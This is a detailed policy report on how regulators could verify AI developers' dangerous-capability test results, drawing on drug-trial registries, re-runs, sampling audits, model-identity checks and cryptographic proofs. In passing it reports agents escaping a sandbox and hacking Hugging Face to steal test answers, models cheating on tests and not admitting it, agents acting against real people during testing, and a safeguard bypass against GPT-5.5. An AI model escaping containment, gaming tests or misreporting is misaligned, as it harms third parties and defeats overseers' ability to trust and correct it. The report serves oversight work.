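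Outside the approval process, many researchers did not post results as required. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) used repeated downloads of the entire American registry, made between March 2018 and September 2019, to work out which trials were due to report. Of 4,209 due trials, 40.9 per cent had reported on time and 63.8 per cent had reported at all. Companies did better than universities and other non-industry sponsors. The US government's own trials did worst, at 31.4 per cent on time. Compliance had stopped improving by July 2018.

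DeVito and colleagues suggest that one reason was an apparent lack of enforcement. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day. Mitra-Majumdar and Kesselheim (2022), in *Reporting bias in clinical trials*, estimated that regulators could have claimed over $5 billion in total, but noted that they had rarely acted. The FDA now sends some warnings. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that two companies received letters in October. Europe has a similar problem. According to Pkhakadze (2026), in *Key Finding*, only 48 per cent of results there appear within the legal deadline, and the European Medicines Agency is planning new enforcement measures.

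Still, DeVito and colleagues could count 1,523 missing results because the registry listed the trials to look for. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science still keeps a public list of overdue trials on its site *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which the FDA doesn't do. Nobody could draw up such a list for AI security tests.

Registration did not stop researchers from changing what they measured. Mitra-Majumdar and Kesselheim describe a project that compared the protocols, registry entries and articles of 67 trials in five leading medical journals. Only nine listed the same outcomes in all three. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, found at least one discrepancy between registry and article in 74 per cent of the large, late-stage trials they examined. Some discrepancies are trivial,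 but somebody has to compare the documents to find out which ones are.

Researchers can also avoid the deadline by leaving finished trials marked "ongoing" indefinitely, and some do, according to earlier work cited in *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*. Other trials are not covered by the law. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted 1,468 trials without results on the American registry in October 2020 and classed only four of them as subject to the legal duty.

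Promises to do more testing after approval have a mixed record. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, found hundreds of required studies behind schedule. RAPS's *Study* reports research in which companies had completed the follow-up work for nearly nine in ten drugs. Both findings can be true, since a company can finish a study years late. A late study could be worthless for a frontier model, which its developer may replace within months.

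### What AI developers have left out

There is less evidence on AI developers. Most of it dates from 2025, before any American state law required a report. It shows that developers published some reports late or not at all, but we can learn little from it about tests that outsiders don't know about.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later. Google's explanation resembles the trial that stays "ongoing", and OpenAI's resembles the trial outside the law's scope. Either explanation may have been sincere, but when a reporting duty depends on a label, companies have a reason to choose a label that delays or avoids reporting.

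California's law closes part of this gap by tying the report to a model's release and defining a frontier model by computing power. It leaves others open. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* points out, for example, that a developer does not have to update its assessment if it discovers a new risk later.

The clearest evidence of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked, and that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. As with Tarn's twenty batches, this can mislead even if every score is honest. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the paper.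 The paper shows that developers will select results when the rules let them. It does not show that they have done so in tests for dangerous abilities, because it concerns a popularity score, which companies want to be high.

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they had kept their voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing models before release and protecting model weights. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 per cent. The average for protecting weights was only 17 per cent. The researchers scored only what companies had made public, so a company that did the work without disclosing it would get the same score as one that did nothing. Bommasani and colleagues describe "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry's disclosure, and the low scores partly reflect this.

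### What must survive an incident

Like planned tests, incidents provide evidence about AI security, and that evidence can also go missing. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get out, then broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to steal the test answers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible.

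California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in the same words. Three of their four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the breach met every part of that definition. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials later said the breach did not meet the state's threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities of it.

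Even a reportable incident might leave little to examine. Arnold and Llerena say the state laws require not much more than a date and a brief summary. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, argues that the laws do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep.

In their list of open questions about the breach, Arnold and Llerena ask how hard it was to escape the sandbox, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen anything similar before. To answer them, an investigator would need the sandbox's settings, the exact prompts, the full transcripts and the alerts from monitoring software. Much of this evidence can be lost because engineers routinely delete temporary test environments and old logs.

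General American law helps somewhat. Destroying records to obstruct an investigation is a crime, and a company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence. But these rules do little about records that a company deleted on schedule before anyone realised there was a problem. An incident-retention rule therefore also has to cover ordinary test runs, since nobody knows in advance which runs will become incidents.

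GovAI recommends that lawmakers specify which data developers must preserve, and that they extend reporting to near misses and to incidents during training and testing. The EU's code of practice goes further than the state laws. It requires signatories to send a final report within 60 days of resolving a serious incident and to keep related documentation for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). "Related documentation" could still mean memos without the transcripts, so an explicit list would be safer.

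If a duty depends on paperwork, a developer can sometimes avoid the duty by not creating the paperwork. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum for those assessments, the company gains by doing fewer of them or doing them badly. A rule that requires developers to retain records has the same weakness unless it also specifies what they must record.

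### What carries over from drugs to AI

The master schedule is the easiest practice to apply to AI testing. A regulator could require each developer to keep one list of all its security tests, including abandoned ones, with the model, date and status of each, and could ask for the list before reading any results. Developers could also name the main outcome of a test in advance, as drug trials do, provided that someone later compares the plan with the report. The drug registries also suggest that a list is useful even if enforcement is poor, because outsiders can see which results are overdue.

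The registration deadline for drug trials would not work for AI tests. A drug company can register a trial up to 21 days after the first patient joins because the results are still months or years away. GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into the Zero Energy network in less than a day. If developers also had 21 days, they could run such a test, look at the result, and then decide whether to register it. A developer therefore has to register an AI test before running it, and it must be possible to confirm this from a log.

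A bigger difference is that a drug trial has a fixed protocol and product, while an AI developer tests many checkpoints of a model throughout training, often automatically, and changes the tests in response to the results. Asking engineers to register every run would produce a register too long for any official to read, and might lead them to test less. It would make more sense to require registration only for the tests that a developer will rely on to decide whether to release a model, and to record the rest in automatic logs.

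That would leave a loophole, since a developer could label its worrying experiments "exploratory". Drug law has a partial answer. During a trial, a company must promptly report serious and unexpected side effects that it suspects the drug caused, even if the trial was not designed to look for them. A similar rule could require a developer to report any run in which a model crossed one of the developer's danger thresholds, whatever the run's purpose. Tarn would then have to report its second network even if it had called the network an experiment.

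AI regulators also lack two things that help keep the FDA's files complete. The first is the power to refuse approval, which gives a company a strong reason to hand over everything. The EU can fine a developer for an incomplete answer, but only if it has asked for the information. The second is a large number of witnesses. A drug trial involves patients, doctors, hospitals and ethics committees, and it is difficult to hide from all of them. One employee can run a security test of a model in an afternoon, and the only evidence of it may be on the computer that ran it.

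## Re-running the tests independently

A regulator that doubts a result can obtain the model and run the test again. It no longer has to trust the developer's transcripts, scoring software or staff, at least for that result. But a re-run often gives a different number from the one reported even when the regulator and developer are both honest, so a mismatch does not prove that the developer did anything wrong.

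*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, distinguishes repeating a developer's test from checking the same claim by another method. To repeat a test, an outsider may need a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which the Forum admits are often hard to get. Repeating a test can expose mistakes in the original, biased scoring, or a model whose answers change with small changes in wording. It also costs a lot, so assessors usually repeat only tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold.

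A government needs both to repeat the developer's test and to run a new one. If Tarn, the imaginary developer, reported its test accurately, the same model should do about equally well when the test is repeated under the same conditions. But an exact repeat would copy any flaw in the design, so a new test is better for checking validity.

### How a re-run works

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published most of the steps (CAISI, 2026).

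DeepSeek had released the model's weights, so CAISI could run the model on cloud servers without asking permission, and DeepSeek could not see the questions. Most leading American models have secret weights, so an evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to test them properly. The evaluator usually also needs the safeguards turned off to measure raw ability.

Before relying on its own tests, CAISI checked its set-up by repeating one of DeepSeek's tests, a set of hard science questions called GPQA-Diamond, and reproduced the company's result. This check matters because a badly configured model looks weaker than it is, and a developer with something to hide would benefit from that error.

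CAISI then ran nine sets of tasks in five fields, including hacking and software engineering. Two of the sets were not public, so DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained its model on their answers. Because CAISI had committed to the list in advance, it could not pick the tests that made DeepSeek look worst.

CAISI combined the scores using item response theory, a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On its scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus should succeed about three times in four on a task that DeepSeek's model solves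 half the time.

### Why honest results differ

The largest differences often come from elicitation, the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the effect of one part of this, the number of tokens a model may use before the test stops. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25 per cent. On hacking tasks, AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million. The best models could then complete 80 per cent of the time tasks that would take a human expert roughly 14 hours, up from roughly two.

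So two evaluators could test the same model honestly, and one could report that it can do an afternoon's worth of hacking while the other reports nearly two working days' worth.

AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task a person could finish in a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that matter most for judging danger. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

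Even a generous token limit can be too low. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59 per cent between 10 million and 100 million, with no sign of levelling off. On a set of healthcare questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

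AISI's remedy is to publish a curve that shows the score at each token limit. If the curve is still rising where the test stopped, the reported score is only a minimum. Cost is a weak reason to stop a single run early, since AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Testing becomes expensive when many tasks are each repeated many times.

Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the token limit is too low for the model to finish anything. As the limit increases, the figure falls because more attempts succeed, then rises once the extra tokens go mainly to hopeless attempts. The lowest point is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but a regulator worried about a well-funded attacker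 should test at higher limits.

Test results also depend on the tools that evaluators give the models. AISI gave its agents software that condensed the history of a long task so that they could keep working. It could not say precisely how much of the improvement came from that software rather than from the models. CAISI tends to report lower scores than other evaluators on one well-known set of programming tasks, and it thinks the likely reasons are its instructions, agent software and token limits.

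A government re-run can produce a lower result than the developer's test because the government put in less effort. For dangerous abilities, the higher result should normally count, whoever got it, because one real success shows that the model can do the task, while a failure might be the tester's fault.

The scoring rules can also change a result even when the model's behaviour doesn't change. The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Moonshot's Kimi K3, another Chinese model, finished it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. Its score is 10 per cent if only complete attacks count, or 53 per cent if each step earns credit. Evaluators also differ in how many attempts they allow. A model with a 12 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 47 per cent chance of solving it at least once in five (1 − 0.88^5), if the attempts are independent.

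A success may not be genuine. AISI reports that every model it has tested for cheating tried to cheat, for instance by exploiting a weakness in the test instead of doing the task. The models did not reliably admit it when asked. If Tarn excluded successes achieved by cheating and a government counted them, the government would get a higher figure from the same transcripts. Someone has to read the transcripts to decide which figure is right.

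To tell these causes apart, the government could first run the test with Tarn's own settings and then change one setting at a time. If it gets Tarn's figure with Tarn's token limit but a much higher figure with ten times the tokens, then the report was accurate but the test understated the model's ability.

### How large a difference has to be

Suppose Tarn reports that its model solved 12 per cent of 100 hacking tasks. A government runs 100 tasks of the same kind, with the same settings and scoring, and the model solves 20 per cent. The government's figure is two-thirds higher, so Tarn appears to have understated the model's hacking ability.

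Models do not behave identically every time, so luck could explain some of the gap. The standard error measures how much the difference between two such results tends to vary by luck:

√(0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.20 × 0.80/100) ≈ 0.052

The standard error of the gap is about 5 percentage points. Researchers usually treat a difference as more than chance only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone would produce one that large no more than 5 per cent of the time. Here that threshold is about 10 points, so the 8-point gap could be due to chance.

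A gap of 8 points would pass the test with about 160 tasks on each side:

1.96² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.80)/0.08² ≈ 160

Even 160 tasks is a bare minimum. If the model's true success rates under the two tests differed by 8 points, the measured gap would fall below the threshold by chance about half the time. Each side would need about 330 tasks to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

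None of this clears Tarn. The results from 100 tasks are consistent with a true difference from minus 2 to plus 18 points, so the government should run more tests before it accuses Tarn or drops the matter.

The government can learn more from the same 100 tasks if Tarn hands over its result on each one. Suppose the model solved the same 12 tasks in both tests and another eight only in the government's. If the difference were due only to luck, each of those eight successes would have been equally likely to come in either test, and the chance of all eight coming in the same one would be less than 1 per cent. But if the model solved only four tasks in both tests, eight only in Tarn's and 16 only in the government's, luck would be a reasonable explanation. The overall scores are 12 and 20 per cent in both cases, so a regulator should ask for results task by task.

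Published tests are often much smaller than this. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model completed a test network called The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, which succeeded in six of ten. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 21, so those twenty runs alone cannot show that the newer checkpoint was better. The stronger evidence is that it also completed a second network, which no earlier model had completed.

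Long, realistic tasks are especially scarce. AISI's estimates for the longest hacking tasks depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more. Running each of those six a hundred times would show precisely how well a model does on them, but would give little evidence of how well it would do on other long tasks.

### Checking a sample of the records

A government may prefer to check the developer's recorded runs, especially if repeating them would take too long. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem when a plant declares hundreds of containers of material and they have time to measure only some of them. A formula from nuclear material accounting gives the number to check:

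n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of records, d is the number of false records, and β is the inspector's accepted probability of missing every false one. If the inspector checks n records at random, the probability of missing any one false record is 1 − n/N. The probability of missing all d is roughly (1 − n/N)^d, and setting that equal to β gives the formula.

Suppose Tarn has recorded 400 runs and 20 of the entries are false. An official has to check 56 entries for a 95 per cent chance (β = 0.05) of including at least one false one. If only four entries are false, the official has to check 211, and if only one is false, 380.

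The official doesn't know how many entries are false, but can work out how many would have to be false to hide a dangerous result. Suppose Tarn's danger threshold is 40 successes in 400 runs, or 10 per cent, and it reports 20. It would have to disguise 20 successes as failures to hide that it had reached the threshold, so 56 checks are enough. If it reports 36, it would have to disguise only four, and the official needs 211 checks. Results close to the threshold therefore need far more checking than results well below it. The official could reduce the 211 checks to 192 by skipping the 36 recorded successes, since a developer trying to look safe would hide the false entries among the failures.

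These figures hold only if the official recognises every false entry they read. If transcripts are long or skilfully altered, the official might spot only half the false ones. Checking 56 records would then give about a 77 per cent chance of catching at least one when 20 are false. The official must also pick the sample at random after Tarn has handed over or locked its records, because Tarn could alter the chosen runs if it knew in advance which ones the official would read.

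No sample, however large, will reveal a run that Tarn did not record, because N counts only the records that exist.

### What government testers have published

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It worked with its British counterpart to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and the two institutes published joint reports that November and December. A wider network of national institutes ran its first joint exercise that autumn, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and found that even minor differences in method could affect the results.

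In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These allow testing before and after release and in classified settings, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the two older partnerships continued on updated terms. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

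The public has seen only some of this work. The published tests from 2026 include these:

| Tester and model | Access | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: Claude Mythos Preview, April | Before general release | First model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts |
| AISI: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, spring | Model and safeguards | One technique got past the safeguards on every malicious request tried |
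| CAISI: DeepSeek V4 Pro, May | Open weights on CAISI's chosen servers | About eight months behind the best American models |
| AISI and CAISI jointly: Kimi K3, July | Selected tests only, because of how the model was hosted | Well below the best American models at hacking |
| AISI: GPT-6.2 Astra, late 2026 | Safeguards off | Broke into a hardened network in 12 of 12 attempts |

The DeepSeek evaluation is the clearest case in which a government's published result contradicted a developer's account. By DeepSeek's figures, its model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The disagreement came from the choice of tests. CAISI reported repeating only one of DeepSeek's tests, and it reproduced that score. DeepSeek's model did well on the tests in DeepSeek's report but worse on several that CAISI added, including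 a hacking test and the two test sets that were not public.

This shows that a government can find out when a developer has chosen tests that make its model look better than it is. The case is the reverse of a dangerous-ability report, though, because DeepSeek had a reason to make its model look strong and Tarn would want its model to look weak. CAISI also isn't a disinterested judge of Chinese models. In NIST's announcement of an earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek, the commerce secretary said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". CAISI committed to its tests in advance, which gives some protection against bias. A weaker point is its limit of about 1 million tokens, by a weighted count, for each hacking task, because AISI's work suggests that a higher limit could change both the scores and the gaps between models.

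The two governments' joint work on Kimi K3 had other limits. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single set of 41 tasks, and acknowledged that this made the estimate less certain. Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of break-in, running its own code on the target, while the best models did so on 20 tasks on average. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but zero successes in 41 tasks is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent on similar tasks, so the test could not rule out occasional success.

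AISI's test of GPT-5.5 found a fault in OpenAI's safeguards, which is probably more useful than a disputed score. AISI's testers took six hours to develop the technique that defeated the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then changed the safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem stopped AISI from checking whether the final version worked, so the public has no independent evidence that the fault was fixed.

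None of these reports shows that a developer published a false figure from a security test, but that is only weak evidence that developers' figures are right. The institutes mostly run their own tests, which can't confirm a particular figure. Most of CAISI's evaluations also remain private, so outsiders might never hear of one that contradicted an American developer.

CAISI has also become more secretive. Reports in June said that the government had told it to stop publishing on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*), though the Kimi K3 assessment still appeared in July. By November the centre, renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Former officials said that the White House had asked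 the centre to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it might bring the centre more influence and money.

Developing methods still helps. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a new chemistry test intended for government agencies, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments in November on draft guidance for measuring how much a model helps a person do something. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI.) Published methods would let outsiders judge whether CAISSI's tests are sound, but not check the results.

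Government testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026, AISI was testing agents with open internet access and some safety filters turned off when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. OpenAI counted 19 events, two involving its GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 involving another company's models. Testing a model at full strength often requires such permissive conditions, so a government that does this also needs to contain the model.

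### China's compulsory filing

In China, government testing is part of the process of bringing a generative AI service to market. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The company applies through the regulator's provincial office and submits its own test results, along with details of its training data and safeguards. Officials then test the model themselves by asking it questions.

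A technical standard from 2024, since replaced by a similar national one, sets numerical requirements for the company's own tests. The company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of these, drawn at random, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. Separate tests check that the model refuses at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

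These are large samples by the standards of AI testing. A 90 per cent pass rate on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about one percentage point, compared with about 14 points for a network attack that succeeds in three of ten attempts. The official tests also appear to have consequences. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models with batches of questions, many of them politically sensitive. An employee of one company said its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the whole process took months.

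Outsiders have only such accounts to judge how rigorous the official tests are. The regulator publishes lists of services that have completed the filing, but not its questions, the scores or the number of failures, so nobody outside can work out how often its results contradict a company's. A company that doesn't know why it failed may also learn to satisfy the examiners without fixing the underlying problem, although secret questions make it harder to train a model for the test.

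The bigger limitation is that the published standard mostly covers the content of a model's answers. A model could answer all 1,000 questions acceptably and still be able to break into a company's network. Moonshot, which develops Kimi K3, operates under these rules, yet the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests. The testers did not examine Moonshot's filings, so their results don't show that the Chinese regulator missed anything it was looking for; the regulator may never have tested for hacking.

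## Confirming that the tested model is the one in use

Even if a regulator re-runs a developer's tests and confirms every figure, the tested model may not be the one in use. The tested and released versions can differ in their weights, safeguards, tools or system instructions (text that the developer puts before every user's request). A company may also reserve its strongest model for its own staff, so that outsiders cannot query it.

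How much these differences matter depends on the test. Findings about a model's abilities apply to any product with the same weights and similar tools and token limits, while those about safeguards apply only to the whole system, including its filters and instructions.

Confirming the match can be harder when developers give evaluators a version without safeguards. The weights are the same as the public version's if the developer only switched off the filters outside the model. But if it trained the model to stop refusing, the weights differ and their fingerprints will not match, so the regulator has to register both versions and see the training records that connect them.

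### The Llama 4 dispute

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 and advertised a score that put it second on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena. But Meta earned that score with a version that people could not download. Small print on Meta's chart described the tested version as "optimized for conversationality", and its answers tended to be long and full of emojis. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. When they tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

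The score accurately reflected people's preference for the customised model's answers, but the model Meta released was a different one. Outsiders found this out within days because Meta had published the released model's weights, so anyone could compare the two. They could not have done this with a model whose weights were secret.

### Fingerprints of the weights

The simplest check is to compare hashes, the same kind of fingerprint that protects test logs. A standard hash function turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, and changing a single weight produces a completely different string. The developer gives the regulator the model's hash when it tests the model. Later, an official asks for the hash of the file in use and compares the two.

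Software companies have used hashing for decades to check downloads, and it doesn't require the regulator to hold the model's weights. But a matching hash proves only that two files are identical, not that the company's servers are running either of them. A developer could keep the tested file on a disk and hash it on request while serving customers a different model. The regulator therefore has to see the hash computed on the servers that answer customers, or have another way to link the file to the answers.

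A hash also doesn't show how large a change is. Many companies quantise their models, storing the weights at lower precision to save money. This changes the hash as completely as replacing the model would. The developer would have to submit a hash for each version it serves, and separate hashes for the system instructions, filters and tool settings.

### Comparing the answers

A regulator can also query the public service and compare its answers with the tested model's. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected answers to the same prompts from a commercial service and a reference copy of the model. Their test checks whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do. An evaluator can then shuffle the source labels many times to see how large a difference in resemblance would arise by chance.

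With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test caught a typical alteration about three times in four (a median power of 77.4 per cent). Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights.

Resellers do worse at supplying the model they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial services that claim to provide access to well-known models. Of 24 model offerings, 11 failed an identity check. One Google model answered 84 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly through the official service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. Measured harmfulness ranged from slightly below the official figure to nearly twice as high, so an evaluator who tested safeguards through a reseller could attribute good or bad results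 to the wrong model. Zhang and colleagues point out that an identity check provides evidence of which model is running but does not prove it.

Small or occasional substitutions are harder to catch. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues trained programs to distinguish the text of four models from that of their quantised versions, but the programs did no better than chance. Gao and colleagues' test also did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from a quantised version.

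*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, improves on this. It calculates how unlikely each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for harmless differences in settings, and counts the answers that still look unusual. An audit takes 200 requests, less than $0.16 in charges and a few minutes of computing. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When 10 per cent of the answers came from a substitute, it detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. But at that rate it never detected the substitute in one setting, where an older release of the same model was served by the model's own developer.

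*API-TAIL* requires a copy of the claimed model, which customers of a closed service don't have. A regulator might get a copy, or it could save a set of answers at the time of testing and use those as its reference. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) takes the second approach, comparing new answers with a stored fingerprint. It tested all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another, with 250 requests per audit. Even the substitution that was hardest to detect differed on average from the honest cases.

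Much smaller changes show up in a model's token probabilities, if the developer provides them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues detected a single step of fine-tuning (further training on a small amount of data) by requesting one token at a time, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Cai and colleagues report that in March 2025 OpenAI provided probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens and Anthropic provided none.

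A dishonest developer could also recognise the regulator's questions and send them to the tested model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore aims to use prompts that look like ordinary traffic. A regulator should send similar prompts from ordinary customer accounts.

Most of this research is about companies that save money by serving a weaker model, whereas a security regulator worries about a more dangerous one. Its methods test for differences in either direction, but fine-tuning that improves hacking might barely affect answers about cooking. The comparison therefore has to include prompts from the fields that the security tests covered.

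### Hardware that reports what it ran

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip hashes the software loaded there and signs the hash with a built-in secret key. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets an outsider check which program ran without trusting the company that ran it.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues used this to run tests that neither the auditor nor the developer could rig. The auditor loads encrypted questions, the developer loads the encrypted model, and neither can see the other's material. The protected program runs the test and publishes the score in a public log with the hashes of the model and the test. When someone later uses the model on similar hardware, they receive an attestation that their answer came from weights with the same hash,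 so they can confirm that the published score applies to the model they are using.

The prototype ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud, with 500 prompts for each of three tests. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as an unprotected GPU (the type of chip that usually runs AI models), and produced fewer than two tokens a second. Newer GPUs have their own protected areas and do much better. Cai and colleagues ran a model of the same size on one, and the protection reduced its output by less than 3 per cent when it was handling 64 requests at once. Neither experiment shows how much protection would raise the cost or reduce the speed of running a frontier model spread across many chips.

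The regulator still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the chip has to withstand tampering by its owner. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract its keys and forge attestations. A developer that runs its own data centre has that access. Secure hardware therefore protects well against mistakes and casual cheating, but less well against a determined company unless inspectors also watch or seal the machines.

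### Proofs of computation

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash. Running the model involves a long series of calculations, and the developer encodes the record of them so that one false step would spoil much of the encoding. The regulator would almost certainly detect the error by checking a few random places. If the proof is also "zero-knowledge", it reveals nothing about the weights.

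Until recently, proving which model produced an answer was too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that an earlier system would have needed about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one GPU produces proofs at about 110 tokens a second, and an ordinary processor checks a proof in about 17 seconds. Proving takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model.

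Proving every answer would be a heavy burden, but a regulator needs proofs for only a sample. Suppose a developer answers 1 per cent of requests with an unregistered model. A regulator that sends 299 requests from ordinary accounts has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one of those answers (1 − 0.99^299). It could then demand proofs for all 299 answers, and the developer could not have anticipated when it answered that these requests would be checked. At FlashProve's speed, with 1,024 tokens per request, one GPU would produce the proofs in about 46 minutes.

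FlashProve has two technical problems. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that by default it checks only one token in each 1,024-token request. It has an option to check a whole reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve also proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. In Anthropic's tests, that version's preferred next token differed from the original's 7 to 9 per cent of the time. Unless the developer served that version to customers, an answer might fail the check even though the developer had not swapped models.

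*Sable*, a competing system, proves entire replies from a model with 32 billion parameters, but this takes 41 to 50 times the resources needed to run the model. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and around 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proving random parts of the calculation as the service performed it, and including the hidden system instructions in the commitment. With the default settings, however, a developer could skip almost half the computing and still pass. Stricter settings require more resources, and the main demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

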